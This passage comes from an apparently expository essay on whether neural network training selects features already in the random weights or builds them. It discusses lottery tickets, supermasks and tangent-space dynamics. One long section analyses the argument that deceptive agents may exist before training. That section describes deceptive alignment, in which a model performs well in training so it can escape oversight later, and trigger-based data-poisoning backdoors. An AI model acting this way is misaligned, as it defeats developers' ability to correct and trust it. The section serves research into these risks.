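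Multiplicative growth requires both weights to start small, and a small starting coefficient does not guarantee this. Suppose the coefficient of an input is a × b, with a = 10 and b = 0.0001 at the start, and has to reach 1. Because b changes at a rate proportional to a, it grows steadily to about 0.1 while a barely moves, and training is lazy even though the coefficient starts at 0.001. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) analyses this imbalance in diagonal networks, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) describes the same effect in linear networks with full layers.

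### When one input's gain costs another

Proportional growth does not by itself create competition. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, writes the training equation for a version of the model with non-negative coefficients as

change in βᵢ per unit of time = βᵢ (rᵢ − Σ Mᵢⱼ βⱼ)

Here rᵢ measures how well input i matches the answers across the training data, and Mᵢⱼ measures how much inputs i and j overlap. He identifies these as the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to model interacting species. In biology, r is a species' own growth rate and M describes how each species affects the others.

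In the example with the values 2 and 1, the weak input's growth rate is 2 − 2β₁ − β₂. This rate falls to zero as the strong input's coefficient β₁ grows close to 1. Alone, the weak input would have reached a coefficient of 2. With the strong input present, its coefficient ends at 0.4 in the lazy network and at 0.01 in the network trained from small weights.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the overlaps are zero and each coefficient grows independently of the others. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple linear models of neural networks, gives a formula for this case. If two uncorrelated inputs, each with an average square of 1, start from seeds of 0.0001 and have target coefficients of 1 and 0.5, the larger coefficient reaches half its target at time 4.6 and the smaller at 8.5. Someone who watched only part of training could wrongly conclude that the slower input had lost out to the faster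 one.

Berthier's theorem concerns inputs that each correlate positively with the answers but negatively with one another. Each coefficient's growth then speeds up the others, and none ever shrinks. The coefficients switch on one after another, with long pauses in between.

Competition can also remove an input that the network has already begun to use. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, follow a case with two overlapping inputs whose correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. From tiny starting weights, the coefficients stay near one pair of values for a while and then jump to another:

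(0, 0) → (0.2, 0) → (0, 1.6) → (−0.2, 2)

The input whose correct coefficient is −0.2 becomes active first, with a positive coefficient, because it overlaps with the other input and can substitute for it. Once the other input becomes active, the substitute is no longer useful and its coefficient falls back to zero. The coefficient cannot turn negative at once. The product uv is constant, so v is tiny while u is large, and v has to grow again from almost nothing before the coefficient can change sign. The input loses a connection it already had, as the kitten's covered eye did, although the connection later returns with the opposite sign.

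In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe the process as a race between inactive neurons. Each builds up a score according to how well its output matches the remaining error, and the first to reach a threshold becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they cannot reduce the loss further, which changes the remaining error and therefore the inactive neurons' scores. Kunin and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the same sequence of jumps as Pesme and Flammarion's analysis of the diagonal network when the starting weights shrink to zero. In the example with the values 2 and 1, the strong input's score rises twice as fast as the weak input's.

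### Selection in the feature-learning regime

In this model, the feature-learning regime has properties of natural selection that lazy training lacks, and neither regime constructs features. Both start with the same inputs and cannot produce a feature that was not among them. For example, the model cannot learn a product of two inputs, whatever α is. When training starts from small weights, the weights on the inputs grow in proportion to their current size, the fittest inputs end up with nearly all of the total weight, and overlapping inputs can eliminate one another. Every input that responds to the example keeps a share if training starts from large weights.

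Training from small weights does change the features, and this would affect training on a later task. The tangent features of each input are 2u and −2v times its value, and u and v change a great deal. In the example with two inputs and α = 0.01, each input starts by contributing to the kernel with a factor of 0.0008. After training, the factor is about 4 for the strong input and 0.04 for the weak one. If the network went on to a second task, a correction would change the strong input's coefficient about 100 times as fast as the weak one's for the same input values. At α = 10 both factors stay at about 800, so training on the first task would give the strong input no such advantage.

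Only the scale of each tangent feature changes, though. A larger multiple of the same input carries the same information, so rescaling still changes how much each input counts. The objection holds only if changing a feature's size makes it a different feature, and then nearly any reweighting would count as building features.

*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) argues for a similar separation in larger networks. Researchers use "feature learning" to mean either training that departs from the lazy regime or an improvement in the network's representations, and the paper measures the two independently. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, the network with richer training dynamics relied on only its top ten features and generalized worse than the lazy network, which used all of its features.

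## Random networks in which training only chooses what to keep

In the diagonal network, selection came from the way small weights grow. Researchers can also impose selection by leaving every weight at its random starting value and training only the choice of which weights to keep, or by freezing the weights and training a small set of other numbers. Some of these networks classify photographs almost as well as ordinarily trained ones. This looks like direct evidence that training selects what was already there, but it leaves open how much of the performance comes from the random weights and how much from the selection.

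### Lottery tickets that still need training

The best-known claim of this kind is weaker. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a random network contains a small subnetwork, or *winning ticket*, which can be trained on its own to match the full network's accuracy in no more steps. To find one, they trained the whole network, removed the weights that ended up smallest, and reset the others to their starting values. They then trained again and repeated the process, removing a further 20% in each round.

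In a small network for classifying handwritten digits, winning tickets kept the original accuracy until only about 2.9% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same subnetworks new random weights, accuracy began to fall with 21.1% remaining, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which properties of a winning ticket's starting weights matter. When they replaced the starting values in several ways, the tickets trained worse. But if each weight kept its original sign, the tickets trained about as well as before, even when every weight in a layer had the same magnitude. The useful part of the starting values was mostly their signs.

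The method also failed at larger scale, when applied to ResNets (a family of deep image networks) on ImageNet (a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories). Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues got it to work in 2019 by returning the weights to the values they had early in training, between 0.1% and 7% of the way through. The winning ticket in these larger networks therefore comes from a network that has already learned a little, so training made part of what the ticket was selected from.

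Finding a ticket this way also requires training the full network first. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis but that identifying tickets before training is still impractical.

### Masks on weights that never train

A *strong lottery ticket* is a subnetwork that already performs well with its random weights. Zhou and colleagues came across such subnetworks while studying winning tickets. They took a trained network's *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep, and applied it to the untrained copy. The masked network classified nearly 40% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They called such masks *supermasks*. Another version of the strong lottery ticket idea treats tangent features as the tickets.

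They then trained the mask itself. Each weight stays fixed and has a trainable number that determines the probability of keeping it. At every step, the network randomly keeps or drops each weight according to its probability, and gradient descent adjusts the probabilities. Scaling up the kept weights to make up for the missing ones helped. The table gives accuracy on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The masked weights have random signs and are all the same size within a layer.

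| Network | Images | Mask taken from a trained copy | Mask trained directly | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the coin tosses with a ranking. Each weight has a score, and the network uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%. If a weight w connects neuron A to neuron B, its score changes at each step by

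−η × (slope of the loss with respect to B's input) × (activation of A) × w

The product of the last two factors is what this connection adds to B's input. If adding it would lower the loss, the score rises. Weights outside the top 30% receive the same score updates, so a discarded weight can return.

They applied this method to a Wide ResNet-50 with all 69 million weights frozen at their random values. It found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of ImageNet test images correctly. A fully trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy, and a Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when all its weights are trained. Within each layer, the subnetwork's weights differed only in sign. More varied weights, drawn from a normal distribution, did not help, and the method reached only 68.0% with them.

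Having more weights to choose from helped. In smaller networks on CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with width even when they held the size of the subnetwork constant. Accuracy was highest when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half the weights are kept.

The quota in this method makes weights compete, since one can enter the top 30% only if another drops out. The coin-toss method has no quota, and its masks removed anywhere from 7% to 89% of the weights.

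### How large the random network has to be

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network always contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a version of this in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a random network with 2l layers contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's on all inputs up to a fixed length. The theorem requires the random network's width to be at least some polynomial in the target's size and 1/ε.

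The depth doubles because the proof replaces each weight of the target with a path through an extra neuron. The random weights along that path must multiply to roughly the right value, and the number of candidate paths needed to find one grows in proportion to 1/ε.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, showed that much less width is enough. For a target of width d and depth l, it is of order

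d × log(dl / min(ε, δ))

where δ is the probability that the construction fails. The saving comes from adding up several random numbers instead of picking one. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.81, 0.29, −0.23 and 0.90. The closest single number, 0.29, is off by 0.08. But 0.29 + 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.38, which is off by only 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and every additional number doubles that. The numbers needed therefore grow with the logarithm of the precision.

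Pensia and colleagues tested the idea by rebuilding a digit classifier with 397,000 trained weights. For each weight, they drew about 21 random numbers and used a solver to search for a subset whose sum was close to that weight. The chosen subsets, 3,725,871 numbers in total, replaced the trained weights, and accuracy stayed at 97.19%. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork. More recent work has looked for methods that succeed in practice. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and describes a way to extract them reliably, using about as much computation as ordinary training.

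The result of Pensia and colleagues holds for every target network of a given size at once, so a random network that contains a good digit classifier also contains one that labels every 3 as an 8. Although these theorems are sometimes taken to mean that a random network already contains the solution to a task, the presence of the good classifier explains as little as the presence of a direction in a large layer.

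### Is masking itself a kind of training?

Zhou and colleagues argued that masking is training. Their evidence comes from the original lottery ticket method, in which the mask removes weights that are small after training. Many of these weights shrank during training, so setting them to zero moves them in the same direction that training did.

They tested this by freezing the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero. The networks generally did significantly worse, except when very few weights remained. When they zeroed only the removed weights that had moved towards zero and froze the other removed weights at their starting values, the networks did as well as the original tickets or better. A mask taken from a trained network therefore preserves some of the effect of training.

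The objection applies even more directly to masks that gradient descent trains on labelled examples. Before masking, all the weights contribute to the output, which is no better than chance. The good subnetwork has no separate effect until the mask removes the other weights. On this view, training deserves credit for the subnetwork, just as a sculptor deserves credit for a statue even though the block of marble already contained its shape.

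Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation network by applying a different mask to the same random weights for each layer, so the layers differ only in their masks. With a fixed pretrained embedding layer, which converts words into lists of numbers, the network reached 98% of a trained network's score on one translation benchmark and 92% on another.

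Counted in bits, the mask that Ramanujan and colleagues found can hold more than four times as much information as the training labels. Marking 30% of 69 million weights as kept takes about 0.88 bits per weight, or 61 million bits. The labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs take about 10 bits each, or 13 million bits. The random weights contain no information about photographs, and a computer can regenerate them from a single number, the seed of its random number generator.

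The 61 million bits are an upper limit, since many masks may work equally well. If a fraction q of all masks is good enough, picking out a good one takes log₂(1/q) bits, or about 30 bits when one mask in a billion is good enough. In that case, we should expect a network to contain a good subnetwork only if it has about a billion possible masks, which takes 30 weights. In general, the network needs about as many weights as the number of bits it takes to pick out a good mask.

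Pensia and colleagues used a related counting argument to show that their theorem is close to the best possible. For the subnetworks of a random network to approximate every linear function of bounded norm with d inputs and d outputs to within ε, the network needs at least on the order of d² log(1/ε) weights. Such a function has d² coefficients, and specifying each to precision ε takes about log(1/ε) bits.

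A lucky random draw contributes little by comparison. Choosing the best of a million random networks supplies only 20 bits.

Defenders of selection can accept all of this. Natural selection is still selection, even though it puts information into a population that no single mutation contained. The kept weights have their starting values, and the masks that Ramanujan and colleagues found depend on those values. I think this reply succeeds if the items being selected are weights. But anyone who makes it gives up the idea that the random draw explains the network's success, because the information about the task comes from the labelled examples, through the choice of mask.

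The reply also fails if the items are neurons. In the earlier example, one neuron computes s + g, where s measures the snout and g the grass. Removing its weight on grass leaves a neuron that computes s, which no neuron in the random network did. The mask has therefore built a feature by selecting weights.

Malach and colleagues proved that removing individual weights from a random network is more powerful than removing whole neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, removing neurons is about as powerful as freezing the hidden layer and training the output weights. Both methods can need exponentially many neurons, or exponentially large weights, to approximate a single neuron that replaces negative sums with zero. Removing individual weights can approximate such a neuron efficiently because it changes what the hidden neurons compute.

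### Training a few numbers in a random network

In other experiments, training controls whole features instead of single weights. Batch normalization, a standard component of image networks, brings each feature to a common average and spread, then multiplies it by a trained coefficient and adds a trained constant. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only these two numbers per feature and left all other weights random.

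In a ResNet with 110 layers, this meant training 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.5%, against 93.3% with ordinary training, and it rose to 82% in a network with 866 layers. Training two randomly chosen weights per feature gave only 56%, so controlling whole random features led to much higher accuracy than adjusting a few weights within them.

The random features account for more of the accuracy here than in the masking experiments. The 8,300 trained numbers hold at most 266,000 bits, at 32 bits each. The six-layer network of Zhou and colleagues reached 76.5% on the same photographs with a mask of up to 2.3 million bits. This is only a rough comparison because the architectures differ.

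Training also switched features off. Between a quarter and a third of the coefficients ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting them to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy. But the network's features did not all stay fixed, because rescaling features in early layers changes what features in later layers compute.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, ran a similar experiment on transformers, the type of network behind language models. They froze the intermediate layers at random values and trained only the embedding and output layers. At a width of 1,024, these networks scored 100% on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, looking up a value earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. At a width of 16, they scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained network of the same width scored 97.2%.

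In what they call *subspace selection*, training the embeddings steers the activations into a small set of directions in which the random layers already compute something useful. These directions are spread across many neurons. For modular addition, the ten strongest directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in the first layer's activations, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3.3%.

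But these networks depend heavily on their trained embeddings. For modular addition, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in circles, as it does when every layer is trained. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy on unseen sums was 0.4%. The random layers could add numbers only after training had produced a suitable representation of them.

The random layers also limit how much the network can learn. On a task of memorizing arbitrary pairings, the random transformer got 4.5% right and the fully trained one 80.5%. The random transformer stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, and the fully trained one stored 2.88. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 did about as well as a fully trained one of width 32, even though it had about 10 million trained parameters and the smaller one had 0.7 million.

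Random transformers can be useful without any training. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a standard statistical method, which predicts by averaging known examples, weighted by their similarity to the new input. Here the information about the task has to come from the prompt, whereas in the earlier experiments it came from the mask.

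### Is ordinary gradient descent a form of selection?

Some researchers claim more broadly that ordinary training is itself a process of variation and selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that the surplus of random weights provides the variation, and that gradient descent selects by amplifying the weight patterns that reduce the error and diminishing the others. The paper acknowledges the limit noted earlier, that ordinary training never renews this variation.

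*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) defines selection more broadly, without requiring a population or reproduction, and includes neural networks among its examples. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels. Finding the right phrase by guessing all the letters at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, it takes about ten minutes.

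Some results in this section support the selection view. Winning tickets depend on their starting signs, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because training has difficulty moving a weight through zero. A weight's random starting sign can therefore limit what the weight becomes. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) develops a theory of this kind of dependence on initialization for simplified networks.

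But ordinary training does not much resemble training that can only select features. Frankle and colleagues found that it switched off only about 5% of features in most of their networks, compared with a quarter to a third when only the normalization parameters could change. Changing the weights also gave better results than selection alone on harder images. On the digits, the best trained mask did as well as trained weights, but ordinary training was ahead by 5 percentage points for the Wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet and by 24 points in the normalization experiment on CIFAR-10.

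Arthur's first condition also fits poorly, because gradient descent calculates which change to each weight would reduce the loss, rather than trying random changes and keeping the good ones. In a network with a million weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss by about a thousandth as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half the time it increases the loss. With Arthur's lock, gradient descent would be like knowing which way to turn every wheel. Shuffling the training examples adds noise, but most of the improvement still comes from the average direction of the steps.

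A genetic algorithm is closer to Darwin's process because it selects among random variants. It keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) uses genetic algorithms to search for strong tickets.

A simpler method called Guess & Check draws entire random networks until one fits the training data, so it only selects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) compares it with gradient descent on matrix factorization, in which a network learns to fill in the missing entries of a table. Guess & Check generalized better as the networks became deeper but worse as they became wider, while gradient descent generalized well throughout. Wider networks have more random weights to choose from, so if gradient descent worked by selecting among them, Guess & Check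 should have kept up as width increased.

Ordinary training may still start from mechanisms in the random network. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms they found in random transformers gradually develop into those of fully trained transformers, or whether full training produces different mechanisms. Their experiments compare the networks only after training, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

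## The argument that unwanted reasoners are present before training

AI safety researchers also ask whether training finds mechanisms in a random network or makes them, because some mechanisms would be dangerous. They worry about a model that has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only because this helps it reach the goal later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, 2022) calls this *deceptive alignment*. Developers could try to stop such a model from forming if training builds it, but if training only selects from what the random weights contain, the deceptive mechanism might be there before the first training step.

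In 2021, researchers debated an argument for this more worrying view on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. John Wentworth first questioned a popular version of the lottery ticket idea, in which a random network already contains a circuit that recognizes dogs, for example. The number of possible circuits grows at least exponentially with their size, so even a huge network contains only a tiny fraction of them. A random network might contain an edge detector by chance, but it would not contain a dog detector.

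Wentworth proposed a different kind of ticket, counting as a ticket each function that a possible list of weight changes gives in the first-order expansion. The random initial weights determine the set of these functions, which he called the *parameter tangent space*. Training then finds a ticket that fits the data. Modern networks have so many weights that many tickets fit, and he concluded from other researchers' experiments that training effectively picks one of them at random. A comment explaining the proposal called it "a selection process rather than a construction process".

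In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski suggested, in a list of claims he expected to be contentious, that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that random networks already contain deceptive agents. This would undermine any plan to train a model so carefully that it never becomes deceptive, because such a plan works only if the model is free of deception at the start. Advocates of these plans had said little about why it would be.

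The argument has four premises:

1. A large network stays close to its first-order expansion throughout training, so training can reach only functions in the tangent space.
2. The starting weights determine the tangent space, so every function in it is present before training.
3. Some functions in the tangent space are deceptive. They do well on the training data and behave badly elsewhere.
4. Training picks roughly at random among the functions that fit the data.

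It follows that a deceptive agent is in the network before training, and that training is as likely to select it as any other function that fits the data. According to a comment under *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a summary of Demski's post, we should expect training to produce deception if the deceptive agents that score well outnumber the well-intentioned ones.

### Present or only expressible

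Jacot and colleagues' result on eigenvalues implies that, for any labelling of the training examples, even a random one, the tangent space of a wide enough network includes a function that fits it. The claim that every function in the tangent space is present before training therefore seems to tell us little about what a particular network contains.

A function is *expressible* if some setting of the weights would make the network compute it. It is *present* if some part of the network computes it now, in a form that later parts can use. At initialization all the weight changes are zero, so the only function the network computes from its tangent space is its own random starting output, and no deceptive agent is reasoning in it. Another comment under *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* points out that in the looser sense a rock also "contains" many deceptive agents,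 since one could view it as a giant mixture of computations, some of which implement them.

The argument that deceptive functions are present before training relies on data poisoning, and it has the same gap. An attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a code phrase, and that reward bad behaviour when the trigger appears. The trained model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. If training can only select among existing functions, the function with this hidden behaviour must have been among the tickets before training began. Since that function also fits the clean data, training on clean data could have selected it.

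One commenter replied with an analogy. Suppose someone could brainwash you into committing murder on hearing a code word, while your behavior otherwise stayed the same. The "ticket" for this is already in you, but only in the sense that the ticket is you. You won't commit murder on hearing the word, because nobody has brainwashed you. Demski accepted that this would remove the worry under the original lottery ticket hypothesis, in which tickets still need training. He thought it fitted the tangent-space version less well, because there the tickets are finished functions. But if the network does not compute a finished function, that function is no more present in the network than a murderer is in you before the brainwashing.

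The comment about selection also compared the tangent space with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method of prediction in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length. The method discards programs that contradict the data and predicts with the rest. Deceptive programs are present from the start because the method runs every program and counts its predictions from the first step, whereas a neural network doesn't run its tickets side by side.

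The comparison with Solomonoff induction has another weakness. Mathematicians have proved that any function computed by a large share of random weight settings must be simple, but not that every simple function is computed by a large share. A short program for a deceptive planner, which has a guaranteed weight in Solomonoff induction, could therefore be computed by practically none of a network's random weight settings.

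### Does training pick at random?

Suppose that a network sees one training input and should give the output 1, meaning "cooperate". There is also a triggered version of this input, which never appears in training. As in the earlier two-example case, let the tangent kernel be 1 for each input with itself and 0.8 between the two, and let both outputs start at 0. Both of these functions fit the training data:

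| Function | Output on the training input | Output on the triggered input | Sum of squared weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm solution | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Backdoored function | 1 | −1 | 10 |

Gradient descent always reaches the minimum-norm solution. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the tangent features of the training input, and most of the weight change needed for the backdoored function lies in a direction that these steps never take. If the attacker adds the triggered input to the training data, labeled −1, gradient descent reaches the backdoored function. The poisoning experiment therefore shows that the function is expressible and that training on poisoned data leads to it, but not that training on clean data would.

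Wentworth's claim about random picking is more plausible if it refers to many different random networks. Their starting outputs differ, and training only corrects errors on the training data. Suppose that the starting outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between the clean and triggered inputs. After training to output 1 on the clean input, the networks' outputs on the triggered input centre on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. About one network in 740 then outputs −1 or lower, which is at least three standard deviations below the mean. Drawing random networks and keeping only those that output 1 on the clean input gives exactly the same distribution.

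Training can resemble a random draw, but one that heavily favours some functions over others. There are about a million possible sets of answers to 20 new yes-or-no questions. If the tangent space can express them all, a draw that gave every function an equal chance would get half the questions right on average. Trained networks do much better, so the number of deceptive functions that fit the data is weak evidence of how often training produces one. Defenders of counting arguments can reply that they mean to count weight settings or short programs instead of functions, but then they need evidence about how many of those lead to deception.

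There is less reason to be reassured about inputs very different from the training data. If the kernel between such an input and every training example is near zero, training leaves the output close to its random starting value, which may well be bad. But an agent that deceives its developers has to get many different situations wrong in a coordinated way. If the outputs on 20 unusual inputs were independent and each had an even chance of being bad, all 20 would be bad in about one network in a million. Bad behavior on a single trigger is more likely to arise by chance, because inputs that share the trigger have correlated outputs, and one bad starting value could affect them all.

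The commenter who drew the brainwashing analogy also objected that a deceptive ticket might score as well as the rest and still lose because benign tickets outnumber it. Demski replied that this could be a good answer if the mathematics held for a specific training method.

### Do large networks stay near their starting point?

The first-order expansion is a theorem about very wide networks with a particular scaling. Later sections take up the empirical question of whether it describes the networks people use. Most of the evidence available in 2021 came from small tasks, on which fixed-kernel versions of networks did somewhat worse than the networks themselves. Wentworth thought this was enough to treat the expansion as a good description of how networks perform on the task they were trained for.

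A user on the forum replied that the expansion leaves out feature learning. If no neuron's function changes, a car detector would have to exist at initialization, which is very unlikely. The user also raised *transfer learning*, in which a network trained on one task needs fewer examples to learn another. A lazy network can transfer only by starting the new task from its old outputs. If eyes counted towards the answer in the old task but count against it in the new one, those outputs make the new task harder to learn, even though both tasks require finding eyes. Real networks transfer in more useful ways than this.

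Wentworth answered that weighted sums of many neurons might change even where single neurons didn't. He also found it hard to believe that networks transfer to new tasks for completely different reasons than they do well on the original one. His first point is correct for a whole layer, as the earlier arithmetic on wide networks showed, but the change is too small relative to the layer to help much with a new task.

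If real networks leave the tangent space, one can still keep the selection picture by widening the set of tickets to include every function the network could compute with any weights. The deceptive agents are then in the set by definition, along with everything else, and no longer depend on the random initialization to be there.

Others have questioned the lottery picture without relying on the tangent space. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that the existence of good subnetworks at the start doesn't imply that gradient descent will find them or focus on them. If larger networks succeed because they hold more tickets, as the lottery picture suggests, then making a network larger would add dangerous tickets along with useful ones. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* gives a different reason why large networks are easier to train. Their extra neurons add dimensions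 through which gradient descent can escape places where a smaller network would get stuck.

The random initialization can matter a great deal even when the network contains nothing harmful. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on teacher outputs that are unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* notes that this requires the two models to share an initialization, and suggests lottery tickets as part of the explanation.

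The first-order expansion can explain this without tickets. Let Δⱼ be how far the teacher's weight j has moved from the start it shares with the student. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by d = Σ Δⱼ φⱼ(x). If the student takes a small step towards copying this output, its weight j changes by η × d × φⱼ(x). Multiplying each change by Δⱼ and adding them up gives η × d², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and the student picks up the trait. A student with a different start has different tangent features, so the sum could just as easily be negative. The trait came from the teacher's training and didn't have to exist in the random weights.

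### If training builds them

The comment that called the tangent-space proposal selection contrasted it with biological evolution, which took a very long time to produce anything like an agent. Evolution is also a selection process, but it accumulates changes over many rounds, so complex organisms have simpler ancestors. For safety, then, whether training counts as selection matters less than whether a deceptive agent develops through intermediate stages.

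If the network contains a working deceptive agent at the start, careful training cannot prevent it from existing. Developers would have to find it in the random weights and remove it, or train on data that it handles badly. If the network could implement such an agent only with different weights, there is nothing to remove, and what matters is which data and learning rule would lead to those weights. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* takes a view like the second, in which "loss functions chisel circuits" into a network.

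If training builds an unwanted mechanism gradually, developers can also save copies of the network along the way, look for half-formed versions of the mechanism and change the data before it is complete. A half-formed version may be too weak to benefit from deception. One commenter in the Demski thread compared this to people who are so bad at lying that it isn't worth their while. If a slightly deceptive model gains nothing from deceiving, the gradient won't favor strengthening the tendency, and training may well remove it.

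But stages can pass quickly. In the diagonal network trained from tiny weights, each coefficient stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped. A developer who watched only the loss before a jump would have seen almost no change, although the weights were already growing.

Deception could still be likely if training builds features instead of selecting them. Hubinger argues that training favours deception whether or not the outcome depends on the path that training takes. If it does, a model first learns rough substitutes for the goal its developers intended, while its knowledge of the world keeps improving. If it understands that it is in training before its goal is right, it can protect the goal it has by behaving well. It then performs well for the wrong reason, and training no longer corrects the goal. If the path doesn't matter and training finds the simplest model that performs well,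 he still expects deception, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to perform well in training, while an honest model needs the intended goal.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also treats deception as something that develops. By his definition, a model with a slightly wrong goal becomes aware of its situation and then cooperates in training so that it can escape oversight and pursue that goal later. He puts the probability of this below 1% for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. His main reason is that a model will probably understand what its developers want before it has long-term goals of its own, so training can point it at the right goals from the start.

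Hubinger and Wheaton therefore disagree mostly about the order in which a model acquires its abilities and goals, which the random starting weights do not determine. Copies of the network saved during training could show that order, but only if researchers can tell from a copy what goal the model has.

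## Learning a parity rule hidden among irrelevant inputs

In the 2021 debate, one user objected that a lazy network could detect cars only if a car detector existed before training. We can't count the possible car detectors, but we can count the candidate features exactly in a simpler task called *sparse parity*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb with many switches, where only k switches control the bulb and flipping any one of them always toggles the light.

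With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate rules.

### Few examples, many candidates

Any wrong rule agrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs. If the right rule is x₁x₂x₃ and the guess is x₁x₂x₄, they agree whenever x₃ = x₄, which happens half the time. Each example therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. On average, 0.6 wrong rules are left after 15 examples and 0.02 after 20.

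The same fact makes the right rule hard to find. A guess with two of the three inputs right matches the labels no better than a guess with none right, so a learner can't tell when it is getting close. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard result that methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need on the order of dᵏ queries, although k log d examples contain enough information to identify the rule.

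Gaussian elimination can avoid this. If we write the inputs and labels as 0s and 1s, each example becomes a linear equation, and elimination finds the rule from roughly d examples. But elimination fails when some labels are wrong, and neural networks don't seem to learn this way. When Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random, a network with 100 neurons still learned the rule for d = 50 and k = 3.

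### Why fixed features need so many examples

If a lazy network's output starts at zero, its output after training is a weighted sum of m functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₘ), one for each training example. The labels affect only the weights, and the functions depend only on the inputs, so the network has to use the same m functions for each of the 19,600 rules.

The rules are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages zero over all inputs. The m functions span at most m dimensions, so the fractions of the rules they can reproduce add up to at most m, an average of at most m/19,600 per rule. With 1,000 examples, the squared error averaged over the rules is still at least about 95% of the error of a network that always outputs zero. Halving the error takes at least 9,800 examples. If the kernel treats all inputs alike, as it does in a very wide network whose weights are all drawn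 from the same normal distribution, then no rule is easier than another on average, and the limit applies to each rule.

Edelman and colleagues cite a general theorem by Kamath and colleagues (2020) showing that any fixed kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples. More width or longer training doesn't reduce that number.

The same count limits lazy training of small networks, even with unlimited examples. A network with ten hidden neurons and 50 inputs has 520 weights, including one constant per neuron, so it has 520 tangent features, which can reproduce at most 2.7% of the average rule. Yet Barak and colleagues trained a network of this size in the ordinary way, and it learned the rule.

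### Fixed features on other targets

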